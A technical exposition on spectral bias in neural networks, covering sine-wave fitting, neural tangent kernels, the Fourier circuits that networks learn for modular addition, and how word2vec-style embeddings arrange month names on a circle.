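A deep linear network learns strong modes first, and on the ring of months the strong modes happen to be the slow waves. Some networks are biased towards slow functions even when the slow parts of the target are weak. Most papers call this spectral bias, but *input-frequency bias* is more exact because the bias concerns how fast the output varies as the input changes. It therefore depends on which inputs lie close together, and one-hot tokens have no close neighbours.

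### Fitting a sum of sine waves

The claim goes back to Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a function of a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, using 200 evenly spaced points. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 periods over the interval. During 80,000 training steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, averaging over ten runs with different phases.

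When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the slow ones first. Rahaman and colleagues then made amplitude increase with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave now contributed a hundred times as much to the initial squared error as the slowest, but the network still fitted the slow waves first. Sequential mode learning would have produced the opposite order.

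They also found that small random changes to the trained weights damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. In another experiment, they added a wave-like noise pattern to the labels of handwritten digits. When the noise varied quickly over the input space, the network learned the true labels first and fitted the noise later, so the validation error dipped early in training.

### Why slow waves come first

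The usual explanation considers how correcting the output for one input affects the output for another. Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ computes $f(x;\theta)$, and gradient descent with a small learning rate minimises half the summed squared error. If $e_i = f(x_i;\theta) - y_i$ is the error on the $i$-th training example, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K_{ij}e_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

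The matrix $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. If training is lazy, as it often is in very wide networks, $K$ hardly changes, and the part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks as $e^{-\mu t}$. The fraction that remains does not depend on the initial size of that part, which explains why changing the amplitudes did not change the order. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network of finite width with the Adam optimiser, so the formula can describe it only approximately.

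The eigenvalue falls with frequency because $K_{ij}$ is usually larger for inputs that lie close together. Correcting the output at one point moves the outputs at neighbouring points in the same direction. If the error is a slow wave, the neighbours need similar corrections and the effects add up, but if it is a fast wave, they need opposite corrections and the effects largely cancel.

For a wide two-layer network with inputs on a circle, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows as $k^2$, so a wave with $k=5$ takes roughly 25 times as long as one with $k=1$. The result requires bias terms in the hidden units. Without them, the network cannot represent odd frequencies above $k=1$, so it can fit a wave with $k=4$ but not one with $k=3$, however long it trains. This is because the ReLU of a unit's input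 $z$ equals $z/2 + |z|/2$. Without a bias, $z$ changes sign between opposite points of the circle, so $|z|$ repeats every half turn and contains only even frequencies. The term $z/2$ contributes only $k=1$.

Rahaman and colleagues gave a related explanation. They proved that the Fourier components of a ReLU network's output shrink as frequency increases, with a bound on their size that grows with the network's weights. Since the weights grow only gradually during training, high-frequency components can become large only later in training. In their experiments, the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies.

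Later work found the bias outside curve fitting. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) treats the bias as a problem for networks that predict chaotic systems, and attributes it to slow components dominating the error early in training. That may hold for its data, but it can't be the general cause, because Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learned the slow components first even when those components contributed least.

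### Inputs without neighbours

Whether a wave counts as slow depends on how the network receives its input. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by placing the values of $z$ along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and giving the network only the two coordinates. With more petals, the preference for waves slow in $z$ weakened and the task became easier. The curve's coordinates oscillate once per petal, so a function that varies slowly over the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

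*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias by expanding the error in the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator (sine waves are one case) and ordering them by eigenvalue, so that "low frequency" means a large eigenvalue.

One-hot tokens are an extreme case, because any two of them are the same distance apart. A fully connected network with independent random initial weights treats all tokens alike. In the limit of infinite width, its kernel therefore has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else:

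$$K = aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Every non-constant mode $u$ is orthogonal to it, so $Ku = au$. Since these modes share the eigenvalue $a$, the network fits them all at the same rate.

The ring of months illustrates the difference. For months placed on a circle, suppose the kernel equals the similarity table $S$. For one-hot months, take a kernel with 2 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$. The table below gives the time lazy training needs to halve the error in each mode.

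| Waves $k$ | Months on a circle | One-hot months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 0.46 |
| 6 | never | 0.46 |

If the one-hot network has $S$ as its target, the non-constant waves grow in fixed proportion to one another, as they do with a single weight matrix. The slow waves are larger only because they are larger in $S$. In rich training, the network also learns the strong modes first, but their strength still comes from the targets. If a one-hot network favours smooth modes of the calendar, that preference must come from the data or the loss.

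This argument is exact only for an infinitely wide network. In a finite network, random initial weights make some tokens slightly more similar than others. These accidental similarities are unrelated to the calendar, so they do not favour slow waves on average. But they can still determine which waves a particular network learns, as happens in modular addition.

### Adding numbers modulo a prime

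In the modular addition task, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime $p$. The numbers are tokens, so the input doesn't indicate that 4 lies between 3 and 5. The task became popular because of *grokking*, in which a network fits its training pairs early and only much later starts to answer new pairs correctly.

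A lazy network is unlikely to learn the rule. For a pair it has not seen, the most similar training pairs share one of its two numbers, and none of them has the same sum. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in the kernel regime have a large squared error on this task, because the task stays the same under relabellings of the tokens. The paper also reports that gradient descent with regularisation can eventually find a solution that generalises, once the network leaves the kernel regime.

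Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a solution looks like. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the computation, the first layer represents each number by its sines and cosines at a few frequencies $k$. The hidden units combine them into the sine and cosine for $a+b$, and the score for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies. The score is highest at the correct answer.

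In principle, one frequency is enough, but the margin is tiny. With $p=59$, the correct answer scores 1 and its closest competitor scores $\cos(2\pi/59) = 0.994$. Adding a second frequency helps because an answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at the other. Using $k=1$ and $k=8$ together raises the margin from 0.006 to 0.32. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed all but a few frequencies from trained networks. The networks failed with one frequency, still had considerable loss with two and reached almost zero loss with three.

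### Why no frequency is the lowest

On a ring that joins each number to the next, $k=1$ is the smoothest wave. But modular addition gives no reason to draw this ring. Multiplying every number by a non-zero constant $m$ keeps all the sums correct, since $ma + mb = m(a+b)$, so it changes only the names of the tokens. This renaming turns a wave with frequency $k$ into one with frequency $km$. Because $p$ is prime, a suitable $m$ turns any non-zero frequency into any other.

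Suppose a network for $p=59$ uses $k=8$. Its circle places consecutive numbers eight steps apart and numbers that differ by 37 side by side, because $8 \times 37 = 296$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59. Its circle would be the smoothest non-constant pattern on a ring that joins numbers 37 apart. The chromatic ring and the circle of fifths are related in the same way.

The symmetry extends to training if the initial weights have the same distribution for every token, because gradient descent and Adam update all tokens by the same rule. Every non-zero frequency must therefore appear equally often over many random initialisations and random choices of training pairs, although a single network can use some frequencies much more than others.

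The target does not favour any frequency either. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) shows that a Fourier transform over the complex numbers splits the modular addition table into separate parts of equal amplitude, one per frequency. Limiting the number of parts therefore gives no reason to keep $k=1$ rather than $k=8$.

The tie breaks if the input code is no longer one-hot. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a two-layer network with quadratic units in which each number is a cyclic shift of one fixed vector $x$, both in the input and in the output. Starting from very small weights, the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of $|\hat{x}_k|$, the size of frequency $k$ in the Fourier transform of $x$. The paper tested this with $p=20$ and a vector $x$ with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and the network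 learned them in that order. A one-hot vector has size 1 at every frequency, so this rule doesn't determine an order for it. If $x$ had its largest sizes at high frequencies, the network would learn those first.

If each month's vector is its row in $S$, the ring of months gives a smooth code. The sizes $|\hat{x}_k|$ are then the eigenvalues of $S$, which fall from 3.73 for $k=1$ to 0.27 for $k=5$. The paper's lower bound on the time before the network learns a frequency is proportional to $1/|\hat{x}_k|^3$, all else equal, so it is 52 times as long for $k=4$ as for $k=1$. With this code, the network learns slow waves first in modular addition too, but only because the code already gives them more weight.

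### What decides which frequencies remain

With one-hot inputs, the waves have to come from the sums. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived how this happens. Consider one hidden unit with weight $u_a$ for the first number, $v_b$ for the second and $w_c$ for each possible answer. Early in training from small weights, the data push $u_a$ in proportion to $\sum_b v_b w_{a+b}$, apart from a constant. This expression compares one list of weights with a shifted copy of another. All shifts on a ring share the sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, so the equations separate by frequency:

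$$\frac{d\hat{u}_k}{dt} \approx C\,\hat{w}_k\overline{\hat{v}_k} - \lambda\hat{u}_k .$$

A hat marks a Fourier coefficient, a bar marks the complex conjugate, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The equations for $\hat{v}_k$ and $\hat{w}_k$ are similar. The constant $C$ is the same for all non-zero frequencies, so these frequencies differ only in their initial values.

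If the phases match and all three coefficients have the same size $x$, the equation becomes $dx/dt = Cx^2 - \lambda x$. With $C=1$ and no weight decay, the solution is $x_0/(1 - x_0t)$, so two frequencies that start at 0.010 and 0.012 grow to 0.05 and 0.30 by $t=80$, and a 20% lead becomes a sixfold one. With $\lambda = 0.011$, the smaller one shrinks to zero while the larger one grows, because only coefficients above $\lambda/C$ can grow. The approximation fails once the weights are large, but by then the unit already has a dominant frequency.

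He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed this competition in individual units. The frequency that came to dominate a unit usually started with a relatively large amplitude and nearly matching phases. They trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on all pairs for $p=23$. Each unit ended with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies.

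To translate this result into retained strengths, we can treat a number's first-layer weights as its embedding. He et al. found similar amplitudes across units and evenly spread phases within each frequency. Each unit keeps only one of the eleven frequencies, but if it picks that frequency at random, about 47 units share each one and the network as a whole keeps all eleven. All 22 non-constant modes then have similar strengths, so the numbers' embeddings are almost orthogonal apart from their shared average, and no frequency's circle is much larger than the others.

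In theory, a solution can also use every frequency. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for one such solution. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that a network that adds $n$ numbers modulo $p$ uses every frequency if it has at least $2^{2n-1}(p-1)/2$ hidden units. For four numbers modulo 47, this bound is 2,944 units, and a trained network of that size used every frequency. Using them all gives the largest margin per frequency. For $p=59$, the 29 cosines add up to 29 at the correct answer and to $-0.5$ at every other answer. The margin is therefore about 1 per frequency, compared with 0.16 for the pair $k=1$ and $k=8$.

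Ding and colleagues nevertheless found only three to five frequencies in their trained networks. These gave each number an embedding, usually with 128 dimensions, and passed the two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units each, with strong weight decay. They measured the squared length of each frequency's Fourier coefficient in the embedding, which is $p/2$ times the retained strength of that sine and cosine pair. A few pairs remained strong, while the others fell almost to zero.

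Limited dimensions cannot explain this, because $p=59$ gives only 58 non-constant modes, which all fit in 128 dimensions. Yet the number of remaining frequencies increased when Ding and colleagues raised the dimension from 16 to 128, and also when they increased $p$. They interpret the dimensions as resources that the frequencies compete for. Since five circles need only ten dimensions, the effect of width must involve something besides a limit on rank, but their experiments do not identify what.

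A frequency's initial strength in the embeddings predicted whether it remained after training. With random 128-dimensional embeddings, the initial strengths of different frequencies vary by about 9%. Ding and colleagues fixed ten initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with different weights in the other layers and different training pairs. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it remained was 0.85. They confirmed that initial strength was a cause by changing it by hand. Frequencies that started much stronger than the rest remained almost every time, and those that started much weaker rarely did, though networks occasionally kept frequencies that had started near zero. A linear classifier that used the strengths and their rates of change after four training steps predicted which frequencies would remain with 83.8% accuracy.

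Weight decay removes frequencies that would otherwise remain. He and colleagues also trained on three quarters of the pairs, with strong weight decay. While the network memorised these pairs, all the frequencies in a unit grew, but at different speeds. Weight decay then removed the weaker ones, and the error on new pairs fell sharply. Too little or too much weight decay can prevent this improvement. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with 10% random labels, networks without weight decay fitted all the training labels but got none of the new pairs right. Accuracy on new pairs was almost perfect with a decay of 0.0001 or 0.0005, and at 0.0005 the network also did not fit the false labels, but at 0.001 training failed.

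The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, two networks trained with different rules on addition modulo 31 both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one relied on more than the other. The paper tested this by keeping or removing a network's leading frequencies and comparing the result with keeping or removing random ones.

The networks of Ding and colleagues and of He and colleagues differ in their embeddings, their weight decay, and whether some pairs were held out. No experiment varies all these factors together, so it remains partly unclear why some networks keep every frequency and others only a handful.

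*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the symmetry argument. A network trained with strong weight decay concentrated on a few low values of $k$ out of 48. This could be chance. If four of the 48 frequencies remain at random, all four fall in the lower half about once in eighteen runs. Counting the remaining frequencies over many initialisations would test for a real preference. If low ones remained more often, something in the training setup would have to depend on the tokens' numerical order.

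### Circles that come from the task

The circles in modular addition look like the circle of months, but they have a different cause. Prieto and colleagues, whose autoencoders arrange the months by their correlations, distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature indicates whether something is there, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as an angle or a coordinate, that can be recovered with a linear function of the representation. Presence-coding features form a circle only if they are correlated and share limited dimensions, whereas value-coding features form one whenever a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle.

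Prieto and colleagues tested this on two tasks without correlations between the inputs. One was addition modulo 113, with 100-dimensional embeddings, three hidden layers of 200 units and strong weight decay. In the other, a network received two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to choose which of eight directions, such as north or south-west, led from one to the other. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two inputs occurred together more often than others.

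They then split each embedding space into the value-coding part and everything orthogonal to it. For modular addition, the value-coding part was the sines and cosines of the most important frequencies. For the cities, it was the directions from which a linear probe could read the coordinates. The probe predicted the coordinates of cities it was not trained on with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

| Embedding | Accuracy, modular addition | Accuracy, city directions |
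|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 97.94% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| Value-coding part removed | 3.11% | 22.43% |

The value-coding part took up less than a tenth of the dimensions. In modular addition, that part has room for at most four circles, while the whole embedding could have held 50. The rest of the embedding is almost useless alone in modular addition, where guessing gives 0.9% accuracy, but removing it still lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

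The loss favours low frequencies when a network learns which of two cities is further north, but it treats all frequencies alike in modular addition. To compare the cities, the network needs a number that rises steadily with latitude, and such a number varies smoothly on a graph that joins nearby cities. The embedding can therefore resemble a spectral embedding of the map even though the training data contain no co-occurrence counts.

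Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how its features occur together. For the months, this check cannot identify the cause, because ordinary text and arithmetic with dates could both produce the calendar circle. Comparing $k=1$ with $k=5$ may help. Text makes adjacent months similar and so favours $k=1$, while addition modulo 12 favours neither, because multiplying the month numbers by 5 swaps the two waves. If a network had a strong $k=5$ circle that the co-occurrence counts do not predict, arithmetic would be a more likely cause than word statistics.

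## Month names in word2vec-style embeddings

Co-occurrence in ordinary text makes neighbours of the months, whereas the data in modular addition with one-hot inputs do not make any two numbers neighbours. Word embedding models learn from co-occurrence counts, and the best known of them is word2vec (Mikolov et al., 2013). In a close approximation of word2vec, the counts alone determine which modes the embeddings keep, how strong each mode is, and in what order training adds them.

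### From word counts to a target matrix

During training, word2vec takes pairs of words that occur close together in a text and raises the inner product of their embeddings. It also takes pairs of words at random and lowers theirs. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short window of text. If words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* measures the relative deviation from independence:

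$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and 0.67 if they co-occur twice as often. For pairs not too far from chance, the entries nearly equal $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words. If two words never co-occur, the entry is −2, but their PMI is minus infinity.

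Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the loss of word2vec is lowest when the inner products equal the PMI. An embedding can reach this minimum only if its dimension is at least the rank of the PMI matrix. Practical embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, and the result does not determine which low-rank approximation they learn. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) showed that when the weights are close to zero, the training objective corresponds to a spectral method with a regulariser. In many numerical examples, this method gave almost the same result as word2vec.

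Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved an approximation of this kind completely. The loss of word2vec contains the term $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for each observed pair with inner product $m$, and $\log(1+e^{m})$ for each random pair. They expanded both terms to second order in $m$. Apart from constants and a factor of two, words $i$ and $j$ then contribute

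$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{m^2}{4} - m\right) + P_iP_j\left(\frac{m^2}{4} + m\right) = \frac{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}{4}\,\bigl(m - M^\star_{ij}\bigr)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Training therefore fits the inner products to $M^\star$ by weighted least squares, with more weight on frequent pairs. No general formula exists for the best low-rank fit with arbitrary weights, and the problem is NP-hard. Karkada and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the loss for each pair by $1/(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)$, so that all pairs count equally. Word2vec does something similar in practice by skipping many occurrences of very frequent words. Karkada and colleagues also gave each word a single embedding, whereas word2vec uses a second one for the word's appearances as context.

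If the rows of $W$ are the embeddings, the loss is now proportional to $\lVert WW^\top - M^\star\rVert^2$, and the Eckart–Young theorem gives the minimum. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, in decreasing order of their eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. Up to a rotation, the columns of the best $d$-dimensional embedding are

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d .$$

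The embedding keeps each of the first $d$ eigenvectors with a strength equal to its eigenvalue and drops the rest, which is pure truncation. This formula holds only if the first $d$ eigenvalues are non-negative, because $WW^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Karkada and colleagues counted 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than a 200-dimensional embedding can use.

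### Training adds one eigenvector at a time

Gradient descent from small random weights learns these eigenvectors one after another, as in a two-layer linear network. In the time units of Karkada and colleagues, the half-learning time is about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{a_0}$. As the initial weights approach zero, the loss falls in separate steps, each raising the effective rank of the embedding. Stopping early then has the same effect as choosing a smaller $d$. Their derivation for random initial weights drops terms that become small in this limit. They expect that it can be made rigorous but have not proved this.

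They compared the approximation with word2vec on two billion words of English Wikipedia, using 10,000 word types and 200 dimensions. One test involved completing analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. Two others compared the vectors' inner products with human ratings of word similarity. The table includes embeddings made by directly factorising $M^\star$, PMI, and positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero.

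| Embedding | Analogies solved | Rank correlation, MEN ratings | Rank correlation, WordSim353 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximate loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| $M^\star$, factorised | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity ratings hardly distinguish $M^\star$ from positive PMI, so the evidence for $M^\star$ comes from the analogies and a direct comparison of the eigenvectors. The word2vec eigenvectors aligned closely with those of the approximate model and less well with those of positive PMI. In both word2vec and the approximate model, the first component corresponded to personal names, the second to words about government, and the third to words about geography. The hundredth component had no recognisable topic. PMI fails because a least-squares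 fit uses much of its capacity on the extreme values of word pairs that rarely occur together. The five embeddings have the same width and come from the same text, so a different target matrix is enough to change which patterns a narrow embedding keeps.

Karkada and colleagues also tested the two approximations separately, on a smaller collection of 41 million words. Expanding the loss to second order hardly changed how the modes grew. Weighting pairs equally produced the clean separation between steps, whereas the modes of ordinary word2vec mix slightly during training. Under logistic losses, the weights often diverge late in training. The second-order loss prevented this, but equal weighting alone did not. The theory therefore predicts which modes word2vec learns first more reliably than it predicts their final strengths.

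### Waves in the calendar

To apply this result to the months, Karkada and colleagues assumed in their 2026 work on symmetry that the ratio $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$ for two months depends only on the time between them. The eigenvectors of the months' block of $M^\star$ are then the sine and cosine waves, as they are for the ring's Laplacian. If $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the rank of $M^\star$, the Gram matrix of the month embeddings equals this block exactly, and the strength of each wave is its eigenvalue in the block.

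The condition on $d$ applies to the entire vocabulary. Twelve dimensions would be enough for the months alone, but the rank of $M^\star$ for 25,000 words can be many thousands. The exact result therefore describes an embedding with at least as many dimensions as this rank, and does not by itself predict which waves remain in an embedding with fewer.

In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. Karkada and colleagues placed the year on an interval from −1 to 1 and assumed a similarity proportional to $e^{-\Delta x/\sigma}$ for a distance $\Delta x$, added up over all repetitions of the year. For many evenly spaced words, the squared amplitude of wave $n$ is

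$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2k_n^2}, \qquad k_n = \pi n .$$

This is the wave's retained strength, up to a factor that all waves share. The amplitude falls with frequency for any width $\sigma$, so slower waves are stronger. With $\sigma = 1$, the similarity falls by a factor of $e$ over six months, and the first three harmonics have relative amplitudes of 1, 0.27 and 0.12.

For exactly twelve months, their formula becomes proportional to

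$$\frac{1-q^2}{1 - 2q\cos(2\pi n/12) + q^2}, \qquad q = e^{-1/(6\sigma)} .$$

The table compares both versions for $\sigma=1$ with the earlier table $S = 4I - L$, in which only adjacent months are similar. In each column, the first wave has strength 1.

| Waves around the ring | Exponential, many words | Exponential, twelve months | Adjacent months only ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
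| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |

The exponential similarity separates the circle from the second harmonic much more clearly than $S$ does. But the fastest wave also has a positive eigenvalue, so a wide enough embedding keeps all eleven non-constant modes.

The real month counts depart from the exponential on the diagonal of the matrix, where each month is paired with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their order unchanged. But it changes their ratios. Adding 0.1 to each value in the twelve-month column would raise the second harmonic from 0.29 to 0.35 of the first.

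Negative eigenvalues cause another discrepancy. In the Wikipedia matrix, they are about as common as positive ones. A model with separate word and context embeddings can fit them, and if the two sets start balanced, the retained strength of an eigenvector is the absolute value of its eigenvalue. The relevant block then comes from a matrix that depends on the entire vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues instead fitted the exponential to the months' entries in $M^\star$, which are easier to obtain. The fitted curves usually missed the overall scale of the embeddings but appeared to give the right frequencies and relative amplitudes.

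The embedding of "May" is shifted away from the circle because the word is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal axes. In another test, they treated each of the 365 calendar dates, such as "January 1", as a single word. Plotting one component against another gave closed curves with the predicted frequencies.

Historical years form a line instead of a ring, and the theory predicts different waves for them. With $\sigma = 1$, where the whole period again has length 2, the three strongest modes complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 waves from the first year to the last, with relative strengths of 1, 0.43 and 0.20. The modes do not come in pairs, so an embedding can add them one dimension at a time. The first two together trace an open loop. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about the wars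 make those years co-occur unusually.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extends the approach to trees. It uses the graph in WordNet, a lexical database that links specific terms to more general ones, such as "dog" to "animal". Like the calendar, this graph does not depend on co-occurrence counts. Words that are closer on the graph co-occur more often. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on how co-occurrence declines with distance, the leading eigenvectors of word2vec embeddings separate the broad branches first and then progressively finer ones.

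### Competition for dimensions

When $d$ is smaller than the rank of $M^\star$, there are too few dimensions for all its eigenvectors, so which of a concept's eigenvectors are kept depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains two cyclic concepts, A and B, whose words co-occur across concepts only as often as chance predicts. $M^\star$ then consists of two separate blocks, and each concept's waves are eigenvectors of the whole matrix. Let both concepts have $\sigma = 1$, with eigenvalues of 100, 26.9 and 12.1 for the first three harmonics of A, and 40, 10.7 and 4.8 for those of B.

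The table lists the waves in the order a wider embedding would add them, omitting the constant modes. Each wave takes two dimensions. The last column gives the half-learning time in a wide embedding with an initial strength of 0.001.

| Dimensions | Wave added | Eigenvalue | Waves kept from A | Waves kept from B | Half-learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, first | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
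| 4 | B, first | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 | A, second | 26.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 8 | A, third | 12.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | B, second | 10.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |

With six dimensions, the embedding holds two harmonics of A and one of B. The next two dimensions hold A's third harmonic, and the two after that hold B's second. Each concept's slow harmonics are added before its fast ones, but a fast harmonic of a prominent concept can be added before a slower harmonic of a less prominent one. Someone who examined only B in the eight-dimensional embedding would find a flat circle and might wrongly conclude that the embedding had just two dimensions.

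The order of the last two waves depends on small differences. If B's leading eigenvalue were above 45, its second harmonic would come before A's third. The same would happen if B's leading eigenvalue stayed at 40 but its similarity were narrower, with $\sigma = 0.3$, because its second harmonic would then have an eigenvalue of 16.6.

Stopping the training of a wide embedding early would not reproduce the eight-dimensional embedding, because the last two waves in the table grow at nearly the same time. At $t = 0.82$, the wide embedding contains A's third harmonic at 63% of its final strength and B's second harmonic at 38%. The eight-dimensional embedding ends with A's third harmonic at full strength and B's second harmonic absent.

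In a real vocabulary, the same words also differ in gender, number and many other ways. Karkada and colleagues analysed a model in which every word has one of $N$ positions in the year and several two-valued attributes, and the vocabulary contains every combination. Season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so the seasonal waves and the attributes occupy separate eigenvectors. If wave $k$ has eigenvalue $\mu_k$ when the attributes are absent, an attribute ranks above it when $N\beta > \mu_k$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly sharing the attribute increases co-occurrence. The circle can therefore coexist with the attributes, but an embedding with few dimensions loses it if enough attributes have larger eigenvalues.

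Real eigenvectors also mix concepts more thoroughly than either model assumes. Let $u$ be a wave over the months, with zeros for all other words. In a $d$-dimensional embedding with non-negative eigenvalues, its retained strength is

$$u^\top WW^\top u = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,(u\cdot\phi_j)^2 .$$

If the wave overlaps with many eigenvectors $\phi_j$, its strength grows gradually as $d$ increases. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of the entire vocabulary can then make the relative strengths of two waves differ from the exact theory, which can look like distortion when one examines only the months.

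### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on the months' co-occurrences with each other. They computed $M^\star$ for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia and replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which set all 144 entries of the months' block to zero. In the resulting embeddings with $d = 1{,}000$, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, with May again left out when computing the principal axes. The Gram matrix of the month embeddings also came close to the original month co-occurrences that had been removed.

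The information comes from the other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. To model this, Karkada and colleagues assumed that each seasonal word $i$ has a preferred time of year $t_i$ and occurs at time $t$ with probability

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is a symmetric function with its peak at zero. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year makes their PMI depend only on the difference between their preferred times. All the seasonal words, months included, then lie on one large ring. Its modes are waves, and for $N$ evenly spread seasonal words, their eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$.

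A simple calculation shows how other words can restore the months' own similarities. Suppose each month has $m$ helper words that co-occur with all other words exactly as the month itself does. Take a wave whose eigenvalue in the months' original block is $s$. In the full matrix, its eigenvalue is $(m+1)s$. The months hold a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of the eigenvector's squared length, so their retained strength is $s$. After the removal of the months' block, the largest eigenvalue for this wave is $\mu s$, with

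$$\mu = \frac{m + \sqrt{m^2 + 4m}}{2},$$

and the eigenvector gives the months a retained strength of $s\mu/(\mu+2)$. With one helper per month, this is 45% of the original strength. With ten helpers it is 85%, and with a hundred it is 98%.

The zeros in the months' block affect a second eigenvector, whose negative eigenvalue approaches $-s$ as $m$ grows. This eigenvector cancels the similarities between months. A model with a single embedding per word cannot represent it. A model with separate context embeddings could, but if it has few dimensions, it represents the vocabulary's eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues first. If it had enough dimensions for both of the months' eigenvectors, it would predict zero similarity between months, but the months' embeddings would still contain the wave because their Gram matrix depends on the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

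The general argument uses two theorems about small changes to symmetric matrices. By Weyl's inequality, removing the months' block moves each eigenvalue by at most the largest absolute value of that block's eigenvalues. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of the angle an eigenvector turns is at most about the size of the change divided by the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues. For a sine and cosine pair, this bound applies to the plane they span. The size of the removed block is fixed, while the gaps grow with $N$, so the angle shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$.

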